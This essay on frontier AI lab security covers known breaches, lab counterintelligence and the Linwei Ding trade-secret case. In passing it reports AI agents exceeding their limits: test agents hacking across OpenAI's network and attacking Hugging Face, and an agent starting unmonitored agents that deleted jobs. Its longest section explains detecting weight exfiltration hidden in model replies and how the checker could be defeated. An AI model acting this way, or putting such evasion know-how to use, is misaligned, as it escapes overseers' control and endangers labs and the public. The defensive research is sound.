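A lab could therefore keep all its promises and still lose a model to China. The essay proposes that labs should, at minimum, protect their riskiest internal models well enough to stop attacks in RAND's OC4 class, which covers a leading agency's standard operations. Labs keep versions of their models without safeguards for testing, and others that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, so a thief who took one of these would not have to remove the safeguards. The proposal would let a lab try stricter security on a few models before imposing it on everyone,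 but the lab would have to know which internal models it has and who is using them.

### Known breaches

No publicly reported breach at a frontier lab is known to have included the theft of a frontier model's weights, though the labs have lost other things in these breaches.

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Internal messages are a good source of algorithmic secrets because researchers use them to discuss what has and hasn't worked.

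Anthropic accidentally leaked information twice in March 2026. A misconfigured content management system revealed the existence of a powerful model, Mythos Preview, before the company meant to announce it. Later that month, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither leak involved an attacker, but spy agencies look for this sort of error.

A more serious case came to light in April. Anthropic pays outside firms, known as data-labelling vendors, to have people rate and correct its models' answers. A few contractors at these firms exploited a flaw in the platform they worked on and obtained an API key, a code that lets software send questions to a model. They could then use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip, according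 to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The contractors got no weights or customer data, but the kind of access they had is enough for distillation.

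In September, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of one of Anthropic's Claude models, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). That is a much smaller team than the ten professionals in RAND's OC3, the class of attacker that SL3 is supposed to stop. The break-in suggests that small teams can now get further than RAND assumed in 2024. It doesn't prove that OpenAI falls short of SL3, because stealing a company's best-protected file is much harder than getting into its systems.

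A lab can fall on RAND's scale even if its defences stay the same, because attackers can improve. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the average time between the discovery of a software flaw and a working attack on it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. A lab that takes a week to install fixes would have been fairly safe in 2022 but no longer is.

A lab's own models can also threaten its security. During a test of OpenAI's AI agents' hacking abilities, the agents tried to hack their way across the company's network and attacked Hugging Face, the public library of models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

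### Why the absence of known thefts is weak evidence

Some people in the industry have felt reassured because no theft of weights has been confirmed. The Washington Times (2024) reported one example, which an insider had described to Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studied the labs' security. A security official at a lab had told a colleague that they needn't worry about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. Harris and his team were perplexed that anyone would expect spies to reveal what they had stolen.

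A state that steals a model for hacking or weapons research has no reason to put it on a public leaderboard, since that would alert the lab, which would then look for the vulnerability and fix it. A company might use a stolen model to train its own, and the new model would look like the product of ordinary progress or distillation.

The lab might not notice the theft either. Anthropic's published incidents show how this can happen, although none of them involved a spy. Anthropic learned about the contractors with the API key from an outsider. In another case, an employee set an AI agent to work on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started further agents that no monitoring system covered. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted many other jobs. In a third case, which lasted almost a year, about 50,000 people working for vendors used Anthropic's models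 without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

In the second case only the damage gave the agents away. A spy would try to do no damage.

The absence of reported thefts is strong evidence that none has happened only if thefts usually become public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 30 percent estimate that some state has stolen a frontier model's weights. If such a theft would have a 20 percent chance of becoming public, the absence of reports should lower the estimate to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26 percent. If the chance were 90 percent, the estimate should fall to about 4 percent. The first case is much closer to the truth if RAND's experts are right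 about how rarely top-level state attacks become public.

A company that does discover a theft may also prefer not to announce it. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, U.S. securities rules have required it to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging the incident important to investors. But the attorney general can delay disclosure on national-security grounds, which would very likely apply to the theft of a frontier model. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress have already complained that Anthropic gave incomplete answers about which other incidents it had disclosed to the government, to those affected or to the public.

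None of this is evidence that a theft has happened. Stealing a file as large as a frontier model without a trace is difficult even for a skilled intelligence agency, and states may not yet have tried very hard.

### The labs' own counterintelligence

OpenAI and Anthropic have started to hire former government intelligence and security officials. According to a Financial Times investigation described in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen,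 twice deputy director of the CIA, and former senator Roy Blunt.

AI companies are also tightening physical security at their offices. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces", and it separates visitors' meeting rooms from private ones. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Constantin cites a bug in an OpenAI meeting room as one of the cases that have made Silicon Valley take state espionage seriously.

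Attackers can also try to gain access by getting hired. In the filing for its share listing, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more of them. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure its employees. Background checks may expose a false identity, but they can't predict whether someone will later be blackmailed, so the company has to keep monitoring people it already trusts.

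Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit, and that knowledge is probably their most useful contribution. RAND gave a state agency roughly even odds of getting its own candidate hired, and competent vetting should lower those odds. But former officers no longer have access to the intelligence they used to read. If the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a foreign service has approached someone at a lab, a former NSA official on the lab's staff won't hear about it unless the government decides to pass it on.

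Lab security teams also cannot protect everyone who deals with a lab. The security firm Proofpoint found that a China-aligned group posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). An expert's email account is less valuable than a lab's, but messages from it would look genuine to the expert's contacts at the labs.

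### The cryptography findings

Until recently, discussions of lab security mostly concerned model weights and the methods for producing them. In December 2026 the public learned that labs also hold discoveries, made by or with their models, that a foreign intelligence service would very much want.

According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December that recent, undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Mehta writes that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software that could break certain encryption standards protecting financial systems, communications and national-security information. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) reports that officials said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. Eight technology companies, including both labs, urged organisations to move as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption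 meant to withstand quantum computers.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the two labs to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The labs did not announce a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

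Much of what protects weights does little to protect a finding like this. If a lab lets data leave its most sensitive network at one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes of weights, which gives the lab a reasonable chance of noticing. A paper explaining how to break a cipher might take up one megabyte, which could be copied in a second. A mathematician who understood the idea could simply remember it. The defences that still work are the ones intelligence agencies use for their own secrets, which are telling few people and keeping track of who knows.

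The discovery would also stay useful for longer than most stolen research. Replacing a weak encryption method protects new messages but not ones already recorded, so a diplomatic cable intercepted in 2024 could still be worth reading in 2030. ynet describes the worry that states are collecting encrypted data now to read it later.

Even if such a finding never leaked, others might soon make it themselves. By issuing its warning, the NSA told every capable intelligence service that there was something to look for, and a rival with good models of its own could search for it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, guarding the findings gives banks,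 governments and software companies some time to replace their encryption, and the benefit depends on how quickly they do so.

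## An experiment in detecting slow theft of model weights

RAND's scale requires a limit on outgoing data at SL4 and above. Such a limit works best on machines that need to send out little data. The servers that run a model for customers send out text all day, and a lab can't stop them without ending the service. An intruder who controlled such a server could hide pieces of the weights in its ordinary replies.

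In November 2025, Roy Rinberg and four colleagues, including Keri Warr of Anthropic, proposed a way to detect this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. As far as they knew, nobody had calculated how much a thief could send this way without being noticed.

### Why capping the traffic is not enough

Greenblatt (2024, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*) had already argued that the size of the weights helps the defender. If a lab capped its total uploads below that size, even an intruder who controlled every server couldn't send the whole file out. Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that a cap could force attackers to enter the building, with little burden on the lab, but later became less optimistic because labs had begun to favour smaller models.

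The difficulty is that a popular service produces so much text. Greenblatt cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is about 600 gigabytes. A service that sends out a terabyte a day could in principle leak a one-terabyte model in a day.

A careful thief would hide the stolen data in small choices between plausible words, so that the replies stayed readable. Replies filled entirely with stolen data would be gibberish, and customers would complain at once. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account could collect the readable replies and decode them.

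### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues describe the problem as a game between a thief and a "warden". The thief controls the server, and an outside accomplice can write the prompts. The thief receives a random string of *n* bits that stands for the weights and must convey it in a reply of limited length. The warden examines the reply and either flags it or lets it through. The thief wins if the reply gets through and the accomplice recovers every bit.

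Two numbers measure how good a warden is. The first, α, is the largest share of honest replies that it flags. The second, ε, is the most by which any thief's chance of winning exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of winning with a blind guess. Both have to be small, since a warden could stop all theft by flagging everything.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In the set-up that Rinberg and colleagues tested, the server adds a random number to each score and sends the token with the highest total. A starting number, the seed, determines all the random numbers, so another machine with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. The main result assumes that the accomplice also knows the seed, which makes the warden's job harder.

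### Recomputing the replies

The lab logs every prompt, reply and seed, and a separate, trusted machine rechecks a random sample. For each reply, the machine checks whether every token the customer received is the one the seed should have produced, given the tokens before it. It doesn't regenerate the reply, because a single different token would change the text that follows. It can check all positions at once, which takes much less computing than writing a reply. If a thief had tampered with 1 percent of replies, a random sample of about 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one tampered reply.

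Honest replies don't match perfectly because computers round their results. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times it adds 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on how many customers they are serving. The resulting differences are tiny and change the reply only when two tokens are almost tied. More than 98 percent of tokens still match.

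Busy commercial services may vary more than research machines in how they reply to the same prompt. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the replies diverged. About 5 percent of the points on the map split into two continuations. When they ran a small Llama model on their own equipment, only 0.2 percent of the points split at all.

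To judge whether a mismatch could be an accident, the detector estimates how likely ordinary rounding noise was to make the sent token win. This score is high for a token that narrowly lost and low for one that was far behind. Tokens that score above a chosen threshold count as safe.

On the largest model, this method gave about 0.1 percent of correctly chosen tokens the most suspicious possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a test of how highly the model ranked the token before the random numbers were applied. A low-scoring token is "suspicious" if it is roughly among the model's top eight choices and "dangerous" if it ranks lower.

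The number of tokens the warden would accept at each position limits how much a thief can hide there. If the warden would accept only one token, the thief can hide nothing. A choice of two carries one bit, a choice of eight carries three, and a free choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries about 17. If 98 positions in a 100-token reply allow one token and the other two allow two tokens each, the whole reply can carry 2 bits, compared with about 1,700 if the thief could choose every token freely.

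### What the experiment found

Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and had four open-weight models write replies of up to 500 tokens. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had 3 billion to 30 billion parameters.

On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector limited a thief to less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical capacity, slowing theft by a factor of more than 200. It wrongly classed about one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous, a false-positive rate of about 0.01 percent. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) build on this result and use the same false-positive rate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The detector performed slightly worse in tests with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

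The experiment's result is an upper limit on how much any thief could send, assuming the accomplice has an exact copy of the model's probabilities for every token. Nobody carried out an attack, and a real thief would probably manage much less.

But the figure of 200 also overstates the detector's benefit, because it assumes the thief would otherwise send gibberish, which a much simpler filter would catch. With the detector, the thief can still send 0.5 percent of 17 bits, or about 0.085 bits per token. If the thief could otherwise hide one bit per token in fluent text (an invented figure), the detector would slow the theft about twelvefold.

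### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs is:

days = size of the weights ÷ (daily output × undetected share)

If a model has one terabyte of weights and produces one terabyte of output a day, a thief who could use all of the output would need one day to steal the weights. A thief who could use only 0.5 percent of it undetected would need 1 ÷ (1 × 0.005), or 200 days. Rinberg and colleagues say that stealing "1000Gb" of weights with a limit of 800 gigabytes a day would take 1.25 days, which is correct only if "Gb" means gigabytes. It normally means gigabits, which are an eighth of the size.

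The file size and the undetected share could both turn out worse for the lab. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker could cut the slowdown from 200-fold to about 100-fold.

| Size of file | Daily output | Undetected share | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 100% | 1 |
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 1% | 100 |
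| 100 GB | 1 TB | 0.5% | 20 |
| 100 GB | 1 TB | 1% | 10 |

After 200 days the lab would probably have replaced the stolen model with a better one, but after 20 days the model might still be among the best in the world. Tenfold compression is a realistic worry. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression could shorten a theft from months to days, as *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika) had reported earlier.

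A slower theft also gives the lab more time to catch the intruder by other means. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft lasting *n* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, a 200-day theft succeeds about 13 percent of the time and a 20-day theft about 82 percent. A thief caught halfway has only part of the file, which is worth far less than the whole. Brown and colleagues also recommend hiding identifying marks in the weights, which wouldn't prevent a theft but could help a lab prove that a model in someone else's hands was stolen.

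The time a theft takes depends on the model's daily output as much as on the size of the file, and that output may be far more than a terabyte. Cankaya and colleagues, who design equipment for checking compliance with possible AI treaties, consider a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. They round the amount of data a thief could hide from the detector to 0.1 bits per token, which gives 40 million bits a second. At that rate, a thief could take a one-terabyte model in under three days, even with the detector running. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the thief controls every reply, but it means a lab can't assume that a 200-fold slowdown would make the theft take 200 days.

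### Turning the limit into an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues let each lab decide how many odd tokens should trigger an investigation. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the obvious rule of raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. On four models, the alarm went off in at least 98 percent of 250-reply runs that involved no theft. That is expected with one false positive per 10,000 tokens, because 250 replies contain roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens. The rule also missed every simulated thief who didn't know the seed.

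Their own test combines weak evidence from many replies. The score starts at 1 and rises when a reply contains a type of mismatch that has become more common than in honest traffic. Other replies lower the score or leave it unchanged. The test raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. In honest traffic the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5 percent, however long the test runs. Allowing another 0.5 percent for error in measuring the normal mismatch rates brings the maximum risk of a false alarm to 1 percent. This guarantee holds only while the model, the equipment and the mix of prompts stay the same as when the lab measured those rates.

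The new test raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated honest runs per model. It caught every thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. Thieves who knew the seed and leaked slowly did much better against it on some models.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatched | Honest replies with a mismatch | Thieves with the seed caught within 250 replies, at the fastest leak tested |
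|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. A rounding difference may send a token to different parts and so have a larger effect, although Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to establish this. The extra noise makes theft harder to detect.

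The test therefore missed every informed thief on the model behind the headline result of 2025. This is consistent with that result, because the fastest of these leaks carried about 0.03 bits per token, well below the ceiling of 0.085. If the service sends out a terabyte a day and each token is about four bytes, stealing one terabyte at this rate would take nearly three years. But leaking a one-megabyte document, such as a paper on the labs' cryptography findings, would take only about a minute and a half.

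### Other ways out, and trust in the checker

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief can send data only through the replies. Their method wouldn't detect an employee copying the weights to cloud storage with a valid password, someone stealing a backup, or an agent carrying a drive out of the building. It also wouldn't detect data hidden in the timing of replies. They tested only text, though images, voice and video contain much more data. Greenblatt points out that intruders might not need to remove the model, since they could run it for their own purposes inside the lab's data centre.

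The method also depends on the checking machine being secure. Intruders who controlled it could make it approve everything. If they could predict which replies it would sample, they could hide the stolen data in the others. They could also defeat the check by altering the logs or choosing the seeds. The machine needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target.

A lab can make the checker easier to defend than the servers it monitors. The checker doesn't have to be fast, so it can run simple code that rarely changes, and it needs to send out little more than its results. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running several checkers under separate teams. These measures protect against an intruder who has broken into the customer-facing servers, but they won't help much if a foreign agency has recruited an administrator with access to both the servers and the checkers.

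Nobody has published a test of the method on a frontier model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model take up 60 gigabytes, and a one-terabyte file would hold about 500 billion parameters. Commercial services also use shortcuts that the experiment left out, such as drafting text with a small model and checking it with the large one. Some versions of this accept any draft token that is likely enough, which could let a thief hide more data in the output.

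Labs could remove much of the uncertainty by making their models' calculations exactly repeatable, because an honest reply would then always match. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that does this for a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed. A lab using similar software would still need reliable logs and a trustworthy checker, but it could treat a single mismatch as a reason to investigate.

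## Linwei Ding and the theft of Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied documents describing the chips, machines and software Google uses to train large models. He did this for almost a year, and Google discovered it 19 months after he began. The documents count as algorithmic secrets, and he took no model weights. Checking a model's replies for hidden data would not catch an employee who copies documents this way.

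### What Ding took, and his companies in China

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job included helping GPUs run efficiently, so he had permission to read confidential designs. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. A PDF made this way is a new file with no link to the original, which probably explains why Google's monitoring missed the uploads.

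Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trial concerned 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets. Some described how the TPU, Google's own AI chip, works. Others covered the machines Google builds from TPUs and GPUs, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, and a network card that moves data between them. Prosecutors said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" that had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

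Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, began emailing Ding about a job. Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. He spent five months in China from October 2022 and helped the company raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips, which was close to his work at Google. He did not tell Google about either company. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds start-ups, agreed to invest in Zhisuan for a 7 percent stake. According to a Zhisuan document, the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform before adapting it to China.

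### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and deleted everything confidential, but he still had more than 1,000 files in the first account. He resigned on 26 December. He had downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks earlier, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), which means he did so after signing the statement.

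Prosecutors told the jury that Google learned about Zhisuan because Ding had presented it to investors at a conference in Beijing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. After hearing of it on about 29 December, Google cut off his access, searched its logs and found the year of uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January and arrested him in March. Without the public talk, he might well have left for China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, before anyone found the uploads.

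### Which controls failed

Ding was a Google employee, and most of the company's security measures were the kind that keep outsiders out. Google had guards, badge readers, two-factor login, security training and software that logged file transfers.

Prosecutors said Google gave access to the secrets only to employees whose work involved them. The defence said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that nobody seemed to understand the labelling system. Narrower access rights would still have let Ding read about the GPU software he worked on, but might have kept the TPU designs from him.

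Google's logs were good enough for investigators to reconstruct Ding's uploads once they had a reason to look. But Google had no rule that would have picked the uploads out from the company's many ordinary file transfers at the time.

Google's system raised an alarm if an employee's badge and login appeared in different places, and it limited network access from China. Comparing badge and login locations is good at catching someone who uses a stolen password, but it is less effective against an employee who has a friend scan their badge.

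Ding's contract forbade competing work, but Google seems to have relied on him to disclose any such work. He began appearing at investor meetings for Rongshu in December 2022, a year before Google found out about Zhisuan.

Google's response was the easiest thing it could have improved. After catching Ding moving confidential files, it accepted a signed promise from him. If it had searched his upload history on 8 December, it would have found the earlier theft three weeks sooner, before he copied the files to his own computer.

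### Theft and economic espionage

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. U.S. law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't have it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Copying a secret without permission is enough for either crime, even if the thief never uses it or gives it to anyone. The two crimes differ mainly in the state of mind prosecutors must prove.

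| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the thief meant to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one (knowing that it would benefit is enough) |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must have intended or known of it | Prosecutors need not prove it |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

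Before the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that he could not be guilty of espionage because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument in 2025 because the law does not require such sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. At trial, the defence argued that Google's loose access rules meant the documents were not trade secrets, and pointed out that patents had already made some of the information public. It also said the files were personal notes Ding had made to remember his work, and that he was following a common path for Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, according to The Wire China.

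The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August, Judge Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The espionage case failed largely because of timing. Prosecutors had dated the thefts from June 2022 to April 2023, but their evidence about the Chinese government came from the autumn and winter of 2023. It included a presentation citing state policies, an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, and a memo about selling services to state agencies and universities. Chhabria did not think a reasonable jury could infer from these what Ding had intended in the spring. The December 2023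 download was late enough for this evidence to bear on Ding's intent, but prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have solved the problem "with a few sentences".

A better-argued case might therefore have ended differently, though the evidence of a link to the Chinese state was thin. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding planned to give it the secrets. Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). The judge had also said in 2025 that he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Vetting researchers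 by nationality raises the same suspicion.

Prosecutors can win espionage convictions with better evidence. A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit (2024), upheld Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage.

Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This helped Ding, because ineptitude can undermine proof that a thief meant to serve a foreign government, as Adams and Brown (2026) point out in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*. But it is not reassuring about Google's security. If a disorganised employee could remove 14,000 pages with a note-taking application, an insider trained by an intelligence service could probably take more, and would not draw attention to it at a conference.

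### What the conviction achieved

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing the theft conviction.

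The restitution is only slightly more than a year of the salary Rongshu offered, so the penalty may not deter an engineer who expects to become rich. Theft alone can bring a much longer sentence. Chenguang Gong, who took more than 3,600 files, including missile-detection technology, from a California company, received 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count, according to the Department of Justice.

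Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)). Defendants in most thefts of know-how could make the same argument, because the owner still has the original and the damage depends on what a rival does with the copy, perhaps years later.

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* argues that the material is "still gone" whichever law applies, which may be too strong. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the secrets to anyone, and the FBI seized his devices a day before his flight. But he had kept the files in an online account for more than a year and had visited China with access to it, so no court could rule out another copy. The investigation probably limited the loss more than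 the sentence did.

The government has also penalized Ding's backers. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus under a 2023 law against trade-secret theft. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The department had only to find that the companies had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft; it did not need a jury or proof of intent to benefit Beijing. Such sanctions give start-up investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from, but these came almost three years after Google's discovery. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets and promised "necessary measures" in response, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

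### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

Engineers can do most of their work without opening the weights, but they have to know a training method to use it. RAND's study of algorithmic secrets, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights", found them in code on laptops, design documents, internal messages, slides for executives and people's memories. The same secret is often in several of these places, so locking down the code doesn't protect copies elsewhere, such as in slides.

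Some of the most valuable ideas are simple enough to leak in conversation. Someone could give away the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in an overheard phone call or at a party. Large engineering systems are harder to leak this way because nobody can memorise tens of thousands of lines of code. Ding wanted that kind of detail, so he needed files.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 attack methods. They took 38 from RAND's earlier list of attacks on model weights and added six, including coaxing secrets out of someone in conversation, approaching former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts judged which attackers could use each method and how well defences would work, and RAND compared these judgements to look for gaps.

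They thought that even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software, because these attacks depend more on the defender's carelessness than the attacker's skill. They worried most about human intelligence, including staff who innocently say too much at conferences. A lab's own AI tools are a newer weakness, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal a secret project to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it.

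RAND modeled its five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, on its security levels for model weights. At each level, RAND assumes that the lab also protects its weights suitably.

| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of what it adds | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Attack-detection software on important devices | Very little |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Encrypted disks, sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for leavers | Small |
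| ISL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Formal secrecy labels, separate compartments, limits on copying and pasting, analysis of unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Routine state operations | Separate encryption for each compartment, isolated networks, rules on travel and reporting relationships | Changes how the organisation works |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Nobody works in two top compartments, no remote work, government-style clearance, living quarters on site | Security comes before convenience, without exceptions |

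ISL3's copy-and-paste controls could have stopped Ding from moving text into Notes, and its secrecy labels, enforced by the file system, could have blocked the upload. ISL3 also includes behaviour analysis, which compares employees' activity with their own past activity and their colleagues', and might have flagged a year of uploads to a personal account. ISL4 adds compulsory holidays, during which someone else does the employee's work and may notice something odd. It also adds "canary traps", false details planted in documents so that a leak can be traced to its source.

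### The cost of dividing knowledge

Compartments are the main defence at the higher levels. They limit how much one person can give away, but also whom that person can learn from. Suppose a lab has 200 researchers and ten important secrets, and each researcher has a 1 percent chance of leaking each year (all invented figures). The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If everyone knows everything, that leak can expose all ten secrets. If ten teams of 20 each know one secret, a leak is just as likely, but the chance of losing any particular secret falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

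The same division cuts the number of pairs of researchers who can talk freely about their work from 19,900 to 1,900. Many of the lost conversations would have been useless, but nobody knows in advance which. AI researchers often combine ideas from data, model design and hardware, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider ISL5's ban on working in two top compartments particularly difficult.

The study's experts mostly agreed that strong protection against leading states was necessary and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a given lab's secrets were worth the disruption. Only one participant was listed as an expert in AI research, compared with eight in security engineering and security leadership, so the study is a better guide to the threats than to how much research a lab would lose to the added security. A lab could, however, put only a few methods in strict compartments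 and leave ordinary research at ISL2.

### Whether ideas spread anyway

One objection to guarding AI secrets is that ideas in the field rarely stay secret. Google published the transformer, and researchers regularly take what they remember to new employers. Rivals also make their own discoveries. DeepSeek trained models that competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks while reporting that it used far less computing power, partly because of its own innovations. If a secret would have reached China within weeks anyway, the effort of guarding it outweighs the benefit.

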